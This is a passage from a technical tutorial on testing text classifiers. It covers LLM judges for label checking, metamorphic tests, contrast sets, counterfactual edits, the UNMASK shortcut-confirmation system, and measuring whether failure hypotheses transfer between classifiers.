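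By human judgment, 42% to 73% of the intended sentiment flips succeeded, depending on the generator and method. A tester who treated the intended labels as correct would therefore have recorded a failure rate of 27% to 58% for a perfect classifier. Each success rate is based on 45 texts and could be off by about 14 points, but the average over all ten samples was still only 58%.

The judges missed many of these unsuccessful edits. Even the best judges' flip rates differed from people's by an average of 22.78 points. The differences in the paper's table are the human rate minus the judge's, although its text describes them the other way round. This is clear from SNLI, where people judged every edit successful, so no judge's rate could be higher than theirs, and all the differences are positive. The negative values for SST-2 therefore mean that judges accepted more flips than people did. For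 example, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 85.8% of its own edits in one sample and people accepted 62.2%, which the table shows as −23.58. On SST-2, every judge accepted more flips than people did in nine of the ten combinations of generator and method.

The human labels are an imperfect standard here. A success rate of 100% on SNLI is suspicious, and Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on words the generators had inserted. The instructions also told participants they were reading explanations of a model's behaviour, when they were reading edited texts. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but a tester can't assume a label is right because a judge approved it.

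How closely a judge matched the human result depended on the type of judge. For each type, the researchers divided the number of cases in which it came closest to the human result by the number in which it was furthest away. Judges from a different model family than the generator scored 2.17 without fine-tuning on the dataset and 0.54 with it. Judges with the generator's architecture that were trained on a third model's outputs scored 0.83.

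A judge related to the generator is risky because it may make the same labeling mistakes. Suppose the generator mislabels 10% of its sentences and the judge wrongly rejects 10% of the correctly labeled ones. If the judge also accepts 10% of the mislabeled ones, about 1.2% of the accepted labels are wrong. If the judge is so similar to the generator that it accepts half of the mislabeled ones, about 5.8% are wrong.

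Fine-tuning causes a different problem because the judge learns the shortcuts in its dataset, and a small edit may leave many of those clues in place. BERT scored 95% on AG News after fine-tuning, yet in one sample its labels changed for 16% of edits, whereas people judged that 73% had changed the topic. Learned shortcuts are a plausible but unproven explanation for this gap. Wang and colleagues mention overlap with the training data and similarities between the models as possible causes.

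A judge from another company can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but so do more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers shared errors about as much as judges from the same one. In up to 28% of its comparisons between two systems, the difference was statistically significant when every judge's vote counted as separate evidence, but not when the test allowed for shared errors. Five judges who all agree may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

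Negation needs particular care because both retracted opinions and many entailment tests depend on it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with models built for such judgments. The maker of one specialised model warns that it may read negation too literally. The general models had explicit instructions to pay attention to negation, but they made nearly all the same confident errors as that model. The researchers couldn't tell whether literal reading was the cause.

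A tester can use *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) to check whether a particular judge is good enough for a task. The method starts with items that at least three people have labelled. A program repeatedly draws a sample of items, replaces one human label per item with the judge's, and measures how agreement changes. By default, the judge passes if the tester can be 95% confident that disagreement rises by less than 10%. For example, if agreement among people is 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement with the judge included has to stay above 0.78. The people don't all have to label the same items, which an earlier test, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), required.

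About 100 items are often enough for the test. In trials with 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 35.3% of the 201 model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47.3% with the best prompt for each. The result depended mostly on the dataset, so a judge that passes on film reviews may fail on retracted opinions. The test can't detect errors that a judge shares with people, because human agreement is its standard.

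### Checking a relation instead of a label

Software testers call the difficulty of knowing the right answer the *oracle problem*. *Metamorphic testing* avoids it by comparing a program's answers to related inputs. CheckList's invariance and directional tests are examples. In general, the tester states a rule of the form

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)),

where *f* is the classifier. If the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ have the relation *R*ᵢ, the outputs must have the relation *R*ₒ. For example, if one text is a paraphrase of the other, the labels must be the same.

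In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 such rules from 44 papers and built a tool, LLMorph, that applies 36 of them. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 on four tasks, including sentiment and entailment, in 561,267 test runs. The models violated the rule in 18% of the runs. The researchers then read a sample of more than 900 violations and found that only 62% were real errors.

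The rest were false alarms, whose share ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the rule and the task, as Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) report in *LLMORPH*. The most common cause was a faulty edit, such as one that misspelled "capital" as "apitpul", which could stop anyone from understanding the question. Replacing "great" with "superb" is harmless in many tasks but may correctly raise a sentiment score. These false alarms come from the edits, so a better classifier won't prevent them.

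Repeating a test doesn't reveal a faulty edit. Cho and colleagues reran the violations nine times. Of the false alarms caused by faulty edits, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real errors. This makes sense because the faulty edit is the same in every run. It is also the same for every classifier tested on it, so it can make several classifiers appear to share a weakness.

Consistent wrong answers also go unnoticed, as in CheckList's invariance tests. In 13% of the sentiment runs and 23% of the entailment runs, the model's original answer was wrong according to the dataset's label but the rule still held. Relations are therefore better for finding errors in unlabelled text than for estimating a failure rate.

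### A procedure for checking labels

1. **Write the labelling rules first.** They should include the rulings on unclear cases and say which answers are acceptable for each item. If *neutral* is defensible, the tester decides whether to accept it before running any classifier.

2. **Use a judge to find bad items.** The judge should come from a different family than the generator, have no fine-tuning on the task's dataset and not be one of the classifiers under test. It should label each sentence without seeing the intended label. Where it disagrees, the tester reads the item and rewrites or drops it.

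3. **Have three people label the items.** They shouldn't see the intended labels or the classifiers' answers, and they need an "unclear" option. The tester keeps an item only if all three choose the intended label, and drops its matched partner if it fails. One reader is not enough, because even the screened workers for ChaosNLI mislabelled about 8% of the easy pairs. A majority of three such readers would be wrong on about 2% of them if their mistakes were independent.

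4. **If the set is too large to read in full, audit a random sample.** The sample size depends on τ, the gap between test and control items that the failure hypothesis requires. If people find no wrong labels among *n* randomly chosen items, the tester can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3/*n*. Sixty clean test items put the limit at 5%, so wrong test labels could create a false gap of at most about five points. That is acceptable if τ is 20 points. If τ is 5 points, 300 clean items put the limit at 1%. A sample of 100, the number of edits in UNMASK's audit, gives 3%.

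 An audit usually finds some errors, and the tester then needs to estimate their share. For a margin of *d* at 95% confidence, the sample size is

 *n* = 1.96² × *e*(1 − *e*) / *d*².

If about 6% of labels are wrong and the margin of error is 2.5 points, the sample size *n* is about 350. The tester needs separate samples of test and control items, because their labels may not be equally reliable. If the sentences come from templates, people should read examples from every frame.

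5. **Recheck the joint failures.** After running the classifiers, people read every item that two or more of them failed, mixed with an equal number that the classifiers passed. Without the passed items, the readers would know that they were looking at failures, and would correct only the labels that count against the classifiers. The tester then publishes the failure rates and the overlap both before and after the corrections.

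## Changing only the suspected feature

Suppose a sentiment classifier labels this review *positive*: "At twenty I thought this novel was a masterpiece. Rereading it, I find it hollow." The error fits the hypothesis that the classifier returns an opinion the writer has withdrawn. But the classifier may instead have failed because *hollow* is a rare word for criticism, because the review is longer than a one-line verdict, or because the classifier returns whichever opinion comes first. The tester can separate these explanations by editing one feature at a time and rerunning the classifier.

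| Other explanation | Edited review, still negative | The explanation gains support if the error |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier doesn't recognise *hollow* as criticism | Rereading this novel, I find it hollow. | Remains |
| The extra length or the mention of the past confuses it | At twenty I read this novel on a train. Rereading it, I find it hollow. | Remains |
| It returns the first opinion, old or not | I find this novel hollow. At twenty I thought it was a masterpiece. | Disappears |
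| It associates novels with praise | At twenty I thought this song was a masterpiece. Hearing it again, I find it hollow. | Disappears |

One review isn't enough, because a trivial change of wording can sometimes flip an answer. Control items apply the same comparison to a whole set. Suppose there are *n* matched pairs, and the classifier fails only the test item in *b* of them and only the control item in *c*. Then

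failure rate on test items − failure rate on control items = (*b* − *c*) / *n*.

Pairs in which the classifier gets both items wrong cancel out, since something other than the suspected feature probably caused those errors. If *n* is 120, *b* is 48 and *c* is 6, the gap is 35 percentage points. Its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*, or about 5 points, so the gap is clearly above a τ of 20 points.

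A control item can rule out a feature as the cause of a failure only if it shares that feature with the test item. "At twenty I thought this novel was a masterpiece, and I still do" shares the test item's topic and old opinion, but it doesn't contain two conflicting opinions. The tester therefore also needs controls that do, such as "My brother thinks this novel is a masterpiece. I find it hollow." If the classifier fails on these controls just as often as on the test items, its problem is conflicting opinions in general. This is plausible because all five classifiers in the CheckList study often failed on sentences that contrasted other people's opinions with the writer's.

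### Label-preserving and label-changing edits

All the edits in the table above preserve the label. If such an edit changes the classifier's answer, the classifier must be wrong on at least one of the two versions. The same is true if an edit changes the label but the classifier's answer doesn't change.

This distinction also helps to define a shortcut. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) point out that ordinary statistics can't separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, since both help to predict the label. For example, simple classifiers trained on IMDB reviews treated *romantic* as a sign of praise and *horror* as a sign of criticism. Kaushik and colleagues call an association spurious if changing the feature wouldn't affect whether the label applies. A bad review of a horror film can become a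 good one without changing the word *horror*.

Some edits that involve a shortcut don't expose it. Suppose the premise is again "Two dogs are running through a field" and a classifier answers *contradiction* whenever the second sentence contains *not*, but is otherwise accurate.

| Edit to the second sentence | Correct label | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The dogs are awake → The dogs are not asleep | Stays *entailment* | Changes to *contradiction* |
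| The dogs are asleep → The dogs are not asleep | Changes to *entailment* | Stays *contradiction* |
| The dogs are awake → The dogs are not awake | Changes to *contradiction* | Changes to *contradiction* |

The first two edits expose the shortcut. In the third, the classifier correctly changes its answer, but for the wrong reason. A tester should therefore choose edits that leave the shortcut and the meaning pointing to different labels.

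### Measuring the size of an edit

The simplest measure counts the words that someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, adjust this count for length:

closeness = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer text).

A value of 1 means that the texts are identical. The table applies the formula to words.

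| Original | Edited | Edits | Closeness | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is great for kids. | It is great for nobody. | 1 | 0.80 | Reversed |
| The judge paid the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | 2 | 0.60 | Reversed |
| The judge paid the actor. | The actor was paid by the judge. | 4 | 0.43 | The same |

Only the largest edit keeps the original meaning, so a tester who accepted edits just because they were close to the original sentence would keep the wrong ones.

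Another measure compares the sentences' meanings through their embeddings. A high similarity score doesn't show that the label is unchanged, because a review can keep most of its meaning while its sentiment flips. When Kalyvas and colleagues had language models edit film reviews, the models could often change their own answer by replacing a few opinion words, while the embeddings stayed similar.

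Edited sentences also need to be fluent, since odd wording alone can cause errors. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) discards an edit if GPT-2 assigns the result a much lower probability than the original. Crowd workers judged that a native speaker had probably written 78% of its edited sentiment sentences and 86% of its edited SNLI sentences.

None of these measures shows whether an edit changed only the suspected feature, and people disagree about what a minimal edit is. Kaushik and colleagues gave each film review to two workers and asked them to reverse its sentiment without unnecessary changes. On average, both workers changed only 25.5% of the places that either one changed. The figure was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and punctuation marks, and 16.2% for the longest reviews. The tester therefore has to specify what an edit must leave alone, such as the topic, the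 old opinion and the order of the clauses.

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that small edits produce simplistic changes, and they got better sentiment classifiers by training them on looser rewrites. That variety helps with training, but in a test, a looser rewrite changes several features at once, so the tester can't tell which one affected the answer.

### Contrast sets

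In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that dataset builders also edit some of their test examples by hand. A *contrast set* consists of close variants of one example, usually with a different correct label from the original. In one negative IMDB review, the editors changed "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" and "quite sick" to "quite happy".

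The editors don't see any classifier's answers, so that their edits don't target one model's quirks. Adversarial examples are almost the opposite, because they change a particular model's answer while the correct label stays the same.

Gardner and colleagues score a classifier by its consistency:

consistency = sets with every answer correct, including the original / all sets.

Consistency is stricter than accuracy. With two labels and one label-changing edit per example, a classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% accuracy and 0% consistency. Consistency also tends to fall as sets get larger. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, its consistency is 81% with two items per set and 59% with five. Consistency scores are therefore comparable only between sets of similar size.

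For IMDB, three people spent about 70 hours editing and checking reviews. BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on 488 edited versions. Its consistency, the share of pairs in which it labeled both versions correctly, was 77.8%. The two error rates, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to 22%, almost exactly the share of inconsistent pairs, so BERT was hardly ever wrong on both versions of a review. Since the two versions have opposite correct labels, BERT gave both the same label in about 22% of pairs.

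The edited reviews weren't harder for people. When members of the team labelled reviews they hadn't edited, they scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions.

Many of the IMDB edits change several phrases at once, so you can't tell from a failure which feature caused it. Gardner and colleagues recommend recording what each edit targets. They did this for a dataset about the order of events, where the tested model was right on 66.5% of the edits that changed the order in which the events were mentioned and 60.0% of those that changed a word such as *before* or *once*. They also warn that a contrast set can reveal a weakness but can't prove there is none, because no one can write every possible variant.

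### Counterfactually augmented data

Kaushik and colleagues used similar edits mainly for training. They paid crowd workers $0.65 per revision to rewrite IMDB reviews so that the sentiment was reversed, and obtained revised versions of 2,440 reviews. For SNLI, workers changed one of the two sentences in a pair to fit each of the other two labels. After three other workers checked each pair, 9,064 revised pairs remained.

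The table shows accuracy in per cent on the sentiment data. The SVM is a simple classifier that uses word counts and ignores word order.

| Classifier | Training reviews | Original reviews | Revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 |
| SVM | 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 |
| BERT | 3,400 original | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| BERT | 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 88.5 | 95.1 |

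Training on both original and revised reviews made BERT much better on revised reviews and slightly worse on original ones. However, the second row shows that the workers' edits introduced new clues. An SVM trained on revised reviews did very well on other revised reviews but poorly on originals. BERT could also tell original and revised reviews apart with 77.3% accuracy. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how the workers tend to edit.

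*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) uses a mathematical model to describe a related problem. Several features of a text may determine its label, but workers who use simple patterns change only a few of them. If they always reverse a review by swapping adjectives, for example, the edited reviews are a poor test of whether a classifier understands irony or a change of mind.

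The SNLI revisions separate the clues in the second sentence from the meaning of the pair. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier on second sentences alone. It scored 69.0% on the original pairs but only 15.4% on pairs whose premise workers had revised, less than half the accuracy of random guessing.

That low score is what one would expect. The classifier never receives the premise, so it gives the same answer to the original pair and both revised ones. If it is right about the original, it is wrong about both revisions. If it is wrong about the original, it is right about exactly one of them. Its expected accuracy on the revised pairs is therefore

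(1 − 0.69) / 2 = 15.5%.

By the same formula, a BERT model with 90.4% accuracy on the original pairs would have scored about 5% on the revised ones if it had ignored the premise. It scored 54.3%, so it does use the premise, though its accuracy still fell by 36 points.

Debatable labels may explain part of that loss. For example, workers edited a premise so that a woman was reading about scissors instead of cutting something with them. They labelled the new premise a contradiction of "A woman uses a tool", but many readers would choose *neutral*.

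### Edits by language models

Writing edits by hand is slow, so Wu and colleagues trained Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2, to generate them, using 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. The user supplies a sentence and can choose one of eight kinds of change, such as negation, deletion or swapping two phrases. The user can also mark where to make the change. For example, given "It is [BLANK] great for kids" and a request for negation, Polyjuice can fill the blank with *not*.

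People then only have to label the results. For entailment, labeling took about 36 seconds per usable edit, compared with roughly two minutes to write one by hand. Depending on the task, between 40% and 63% of the edits kept the original label, and Wu and colleagues left those out of the contrast sets.

Newer language models can follow more detailed instructions. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) first searched SNLI for two-word phrases associated with one label. "Nobody is", for example, occurs in 1,784 second sentences, all of them contradictions. GPT-5 mini then edited the premises of pairs with such phrases and left the second sentences unchanged. In one pair, the premise describes two boys jumping on a trampoline, and the second sentence is "The boys are outside." Adding *inside* to the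 premise changed the label from *entailment* to *contradiction*. After the edits, each phrase occurs equally often with two different labels, so the phrase alone no longer determines the label.

The table compares contrast sets by who or what made the edits. All figures are percentages.

| Editor | Task and classifier | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, edited | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (Gardner and colleagues) | Sentiment, BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
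| Polyjuice | Sentiment, RoBERTa | 93.8 | 84.9 | 76.1 |
| Polyjuice | Entailment, RoBERTa | 91.6 | 72.3 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5 mini (Román Jaimes) | Entailment, ELECTRA-Small | – | – | 63.5 |

Polyjuice's edits caused about the same drop on sentiment as the researchers' edits, though the classifiers and texts differ. Román Jaimes retrained ELECTRA-Small, a small relative of BERT, on similar edited pairs mixed with ordinary ones. Its consistency rose to 81.0%, and accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell by only one point. GPT-5 mini wrote the edits for both training and testing, so the classifier may partly have learned patterns in that model's edits.

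Edits can also refine a failure hypothesis. Wu and colleagues used Polyjuice to add negations to second sentences that a RoBERTa classifier had correctly labelled *neutral*. Adding *not* or *n't* changed the answer to *contradiction* in about 43% of cases. Replacing a word such as *the* or *a* with *no* changed it in 92.8% of 180 cases. Some of these new answers were correct, so the figures aren't failure rates. But they suggest testing *no* separately from *not*, because a single failure rate for "negation" would average two different results.

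Language models can also edit a text so that their own answer changes, but the correct label may not change with it. Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, both since superseded. Each model labelled a text, edited it and then labelled the edited version. The share of edits that changed the model's own answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

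The researchers also measured what share of the edits fell on words that people had marked as evidence for the label. When they asked a model to name the key words before editing, this share rose and the edits became smaller, but the edits changed the model's answer less often. An edit can therefore look well targeted to a person without changing the classifier's decision.

### From a correlation in the data to use by a model

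A feature that goes with a label in the training data is only a candidate shortcut, because a classifier may not have learned to use it. *UNMASK*, a system from August 2026, tests for this difference by removing the feature and measuring the change in the classifier's probability. It works in five steps:

1. **Propose rules.** GPT-4o reads batches of MNLI training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any sentence pair, such as "the second sentence contains a negation word". After repairs and the removal of duplicates, 172 of 625 suggestions remained.

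2. **Test the correlation.** For each rule and label, the system computes

   odds ratio = odds of the label when the rule is true / odds of the label when it is false.

Contradictions make up 53% of pairs whose second sentence contains a negation word and about 28% of other pairs, an odds ratio of almost 3. A rule must pass a significance test that corrects for the number of rules tried, then pass again on held-out examples. The system keeps the ten best rules.

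3. **Look for signs of use.** The system checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often when the rule is true but the correct label is different. All ten rules passed for both BERT and RoBERTa. This is still only a correlation, because those examples may have other features in common.

4. **Remove the feature.** GPT-4o edits sentence pairs so that the rule becomes false but the correct label stays the same. Each edit has to pass two checks. The program tests whether the rule is now false, and a judge model, Qwen3-32B, labels the edited pair without seeing the expected answer. GPT-4o can revise a rejected edit using feedback.

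5. **Measure the change.** For each accepted pair,

   Δ*p* = probability of the associated label for the edited text − its probability for the original.

The system counts a feature as used if the average Δ*p* is below −3 percentage points and a paired *t*-test comparing each edited text with its original is significant at the 1% level.

*UNMASK* confirmed nine of the ten features in BERT and six in RoBERTa. It confirmed the same features in three training runs with different random seeds. In the table, Δ*p* is in percentage points.

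| Feature | Label | Odds ratio | Average Δ*p* | Confirmed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| *Never*, *none*, *nothing* or *nowhere* in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Both |
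| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| *All*, *never* or a similar word in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| *There*, *was*, *is* or *are* in the premise, *no* or *none* in the second sentence | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| *And*, *but* or *however* in the premise, *never* or *always* in the second sentence | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
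| *Always*, *all* or *every* in the premise, *never*, *none* or *no* in the second sentence | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

Stronger correlations did not reliably mean larger effects. Sharing more than two words had a fairly low odds ratio but the largest effect. BERT and RoBERTa were both trained on the same MNLI data, so the correlations alone can't explain why three features affected only BERT. Differences in pretraining are one possible reason.

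Whether the models use the feature in the last row remains open. It had the highest odds ratio but failed the test in both models, and *UNMASK* concludes that neither model uses it. But the test had only 27 edited pairs. If the true effect were as large as the measured one, a test that small would detect it only about a third of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it at the 1% level would require about 120 pairs. The average change was also larger than for two of the features that passed in BERT.

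### Why no sentiment feature passed

The system also ran on BERT classifiers for SST-2 and IMDB. It found ten features for each dataset, nearly all of them lists of opinion words such as *superb*, *excellent* and *wonderful*. Five SST-2 features and eight IMDB features had enough examples to test, and none passed. The average change was only −0.26 points on SST-2 and −0.67 on IMDB. These results come from a single training run per dataset, with no RoBERTa model for comparison.

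The edits had to remove the listed words while keeping the review positive, so the edited review still expressed praise in other words, and BERT recognised it. The results therefore don't mean that BERT ignores words such as *excellent*. This kind of edit can't measure how much a classifier relies on a word that carries the meaning of the label.

The results also do not rule out shortcuts in sentiment classifiers. The DistilBERT classifier has one, since its prediction changes with the country where a film was made, but a list of opinion words would not reveal it.

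### What else an edit can change

The two checks don't catch every bad edit. In *UNMASK*'s worked example, GPT-4o had to remove the negation words from a sentence about temples in Nepal, but in its edited version the temples "cannot use the pagoda form". The program accepted the edit because the rule's word list includes *can't* but not *cannot*. Such edits can make a real effect look smaller.

Edits that change the correct label can make an effect look larger. A human reviewer read 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the original label: 45 of 50 for entailment and 49 of 50 for toxic comments. The audit included no sentiment edits. Most of the problems were subtle, such as *never* becoming *rarely*, and the reviewer counted borderline cases as failures.

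Even so, if 10% of entailment edits change the label, a perfect classifier's probability for the old label should fall by up to 10 points on average, which is more than several of the measured effects. Changed labels probably don't explain the effects of the three features confirmed only in BERT, because the same edits moved RoBERTa's probability by less than three points. But changed labels could account for much of the effect of the two contradiction features confirmed in both models.

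Another problem is that *UNMASK* removes several features at once. If a sentence pair fits four rules, GPT-4o tries to make all four false, and the full change in probability counts towards each rule it makes false. The measured effect of any one feature is therefore an upper limit. In the toxicity experiment, all ten features passed this way, but exclamations and interjections failed in BERT when GPT-4o removed that feature alone. To separate two features, a tester can write four versions of each sentence: with both features, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither.

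Any rewrite may also lower the probability, whatever it removes. The originals come from the data on which the classifiers trained, so a classifier may be unusually confident about them. Reducing word overlap also means bringing in new words, which may be rarer. *UNMASK* compares each edited pair only with its original. A tester can add a *placebo edit*, which changes about as many words but leaves the suspected feature in place, and compute

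effect of the feature = average Δ*p* after removal − average Δ*p* after the placebo edit.

A drop in probability isn't necessarily an error, either. If the probability of *entailment* falls from 99% to 84%, the answer stays the same. The test showed that both BERT and RoBERTa use word overlap. But on the HANS pairs where overlap gives the wrong answer, BERT was usually wrong, while RoBERTa was right 80.5% of the time. The edits show that a feature influences a classifier, but the tester still needs items like those in HANS to measure how often that influence causes wrong answers.

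Finally, the system can find only shortcuts that someone can write as a rule about the text. *UNMASK* lists topic and style among the shortcuts the system would miss. A person or a language model can still make the edits for a condition stated in words, such as a retracted opinion, and the tester can then use the same calculation.

For the review of the novel, the removal edit replaces "I thought this novel was a masterpiece" with "I read this novel on a train". The placebo edit changes "At twenty I thought this novel" to "At nineteen I believed this book". If the probability of *positive* is 80% for the original, 15% after the removal and 74% after the placebo edit, then removing the old opinion lowers the probability by 59 points more than the placebo edit does, and it corrects the classifier's answer. If the same happens across most of the 120 pairs, and the classifier handles "My brother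 thinks this novel is a masterpiece. I find it hollow" correctly, the retracted opinion is the most likely cause of the errors.

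## Running the same tests on other classifiers

If a tester finds that a sentiment classifier classifies texts by opinions their writers have withdrawn, they will usually want to know whether other classifiers do the same. For example, a firm may want to replace the classifier or have a second one check its answers, and the second is a poor check if it fails on the same texts.

### Item transfer and hypothesis transfer

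A test item transfers when a second classifier also gets it wrong. Transfer shows that the two classifiers fail on the same item, but not that they fail for the same reason. Suppose classifier A labels this review *positive*: "At twenty I thought this novel was a masterpiece. Rereading it, I find it hollow." If classifier B also labels it *positive*, B may have the same weakness as A, or it may not recognise *hollow* as criticism.

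To test whether the hypothesis transfers to classifier B, the tester writes new retracted opinions and matched controls, and keeps every item with a sound label, regardless of how any classifier answers it. The hypothesis transfers if B fails clearly more often on the test items than on the controls. HANS is a test of this kind, because McCoy and colleagues wrote its sentence pairs from a hypothesis and ran all of them on four classifiers.

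A failure hypothesis can hold for a second classifier even if few of the sentences that fooled the first also fool the second. For example, two classifiers might both have trouble with retracted opinions, but often on different sentences. Classifier A might fail mainly when the old opinion comes last, and classifier B mainly when the writer doesn't state the new opinion.

### Measuring transfer

For hypothesis transfer, the tester computes the usual gap between the failure rates on test items and control items, once for each classifier.

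For item transfer, the tester looks only at the test items that A fails:

B's failure rate where A fails = test items both fail / test items A fails.

This rate means little by itself, so the tester compares it with B's failure rate on all the test items.

Suppose there are 500 test items and 500 controls. A fails 60% of the test items and 5% of the controls. B fails 35% and 4%, and both classifiers fail 30% of the test items. The test items then divide as follows:

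| | A fails | A is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B fails | 150 | 25 | 175 |
| B is right | 150 | 175 | 325 |
| Total | 300 | 200 | 500 |

The gap is 55 percentage points for A and 31 for B. B fails half of the items that A fails, compared with 35% of all test items. If their errors were unrelated, they would share failures on about 21% of the items (0.60 × 0.35), but they share failures on 30%.

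The 35% includes the items A fails, so it understates the contrast. On the items A gets right, B fails only 25 of 200, or 12.5%.

If the items are independent, the standard error of a failure rate *f* on *n* items is √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*). The standard error of a difference between two separate groups is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. This gives the following 95% intervals:

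| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A's gap | 55 points | 50 to 60 |
| B's gap | 31 points | 26 to 36 |
| B's failure rate where A fails | 50% | 44% to 56% |
| B's failure rate where A is right | 12.5% | 8% to 17% |

If the tester set τ, the smallest gap that counts, at 20 points, the hypothesis clearly transfers to B. The result is less certain if the items come from templates. Suppose 25 frames have 20 fillings each, and the correlation between results on the same frame is 0.5. The design effect is then 10.5, so the intervals are about three times as wide. B's gap could be from 16 to 46 points, so it may be below τ.

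These intervals also don't account for chance differences in training. If the tester can train the classifiers, it is worth training each one several times from different random starting points and reporting how much the gap varies.

The two measures can give different answers:

| Is B's gap above τ? | Does B fail more often where A fails? | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both classifiers have the weakness, and the same sentences tend to expose it |
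| Yes | No | Both have the weakness, but different sentences expose it |
| No | Yes | Some sentences are hard for both classifiers or have wrong labels, but the hypothesis doesn't transfer |
| No | No | There is no sign that B shares the weakness |

"No" in the first column should mean that B's whole interval lies below τ. An interval from 2 to 30 points is inconclusive. The tester also needs to check the failure rate on the control items. A classifier that fails 45% of the test items and 40% of the controls has a small gap only because it does badly on both.

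With more than two labels, B shares A's weakness only if it gives the wrong answer that the hypothesis predicts. If A labels neutral pairs with high word overlap as *entailment* and B labels them as *contradiction*, they fail on the same pairs but don't share the weakness.

### Why A's failures make a poor test set

By this point the tester probably has a list of sentences that A gets wrong and may be tempted to run B on those. The table shows what would happen in the example.

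| Items the tester keeps | A's failure rate | B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 test items | 60% | 35% |
| The 300 that A fails | 100% | 50% |
| The 175 that B fails | 86% | 100% |

The classifier used to choose the items looks worse than the other because its failure rate on them is 100% by construction, so the tester can't compare the two rates. B's 50% in the second row also overstates how often it fails. Although B wasn't used to choose those items, they include more than their share of sentences that are hard for both classifiers.

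This kind of selection can even create apparent transfer where there is no particular weakness. Suppose A and B each fail on 5% of all sentences, and both fail on the same 2% of all sentences, perhaps because those sentences are confusing. A tester who collects A's failures will find that B fails on 40% of them, compared with 5% of all sentences. Any failure hypothesis the tester wrote to describe the collection would then seem to transfer to B.

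In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the effects of selection on four datasets, including SNLI and MNLI. They used 18 models, among them versions of BERT, RoBERTa and the stronger DeBERTa. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the texts and removed the validation examples that these classifiers usually got right. They repeated this until few such examples were left, then tested separately trained copies of all 18 models on the remaining examples.

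Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% on the examples selected with the strongest DeBERTa model. The scores were so close together that a few examples could change the ranking, and the ranking also depended on which model was used to select the examples.

Models did especially badly on examples selected with the same pretrained model. Almost all of them fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. Phang and colleagues trained the tested copies separately, so the penalty extends beyond the exact classifier that chose the examples. Failures collected from one RoBERTa classifier are therefore likely to be unfairly hard for other RoBERTa classifiers too.

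Using a model to select examples also favours those with doubtful labels. The stronger the selecting model was, the less the human annotators had agreed on the examples that remained. Wrong or debatable labels can look like a shared weakness because they make classifiers appear to fail on the same examples.

The same problem can arise when people write the items. For the ANLI dataset, crowd workers tried to write entailment pairs that a particular model would get wrong, which was RoBERTa-large in the second and third rounds. Phang and colleagues trained a range of models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on these pairs. Most did about as well as guessing, the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-large did much worse than guessing. Its score mainly reflects how the workers chose the pairs, so it doesn't show that RoBERTa-large is worse at entailment than the other models.

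If the tester forms a hypothesis from classifier A's errors, testing it on new items still compares A with classifier B only on that hypothesis. If every hypothesis comes from A's errors, the tests will miss weaknesses that only B has. To compare the classifiers more broadly, the tester has to form hypotheses from B's errors too.

### SYNTHEVAL: twelve patterns and two sentiment classifiers

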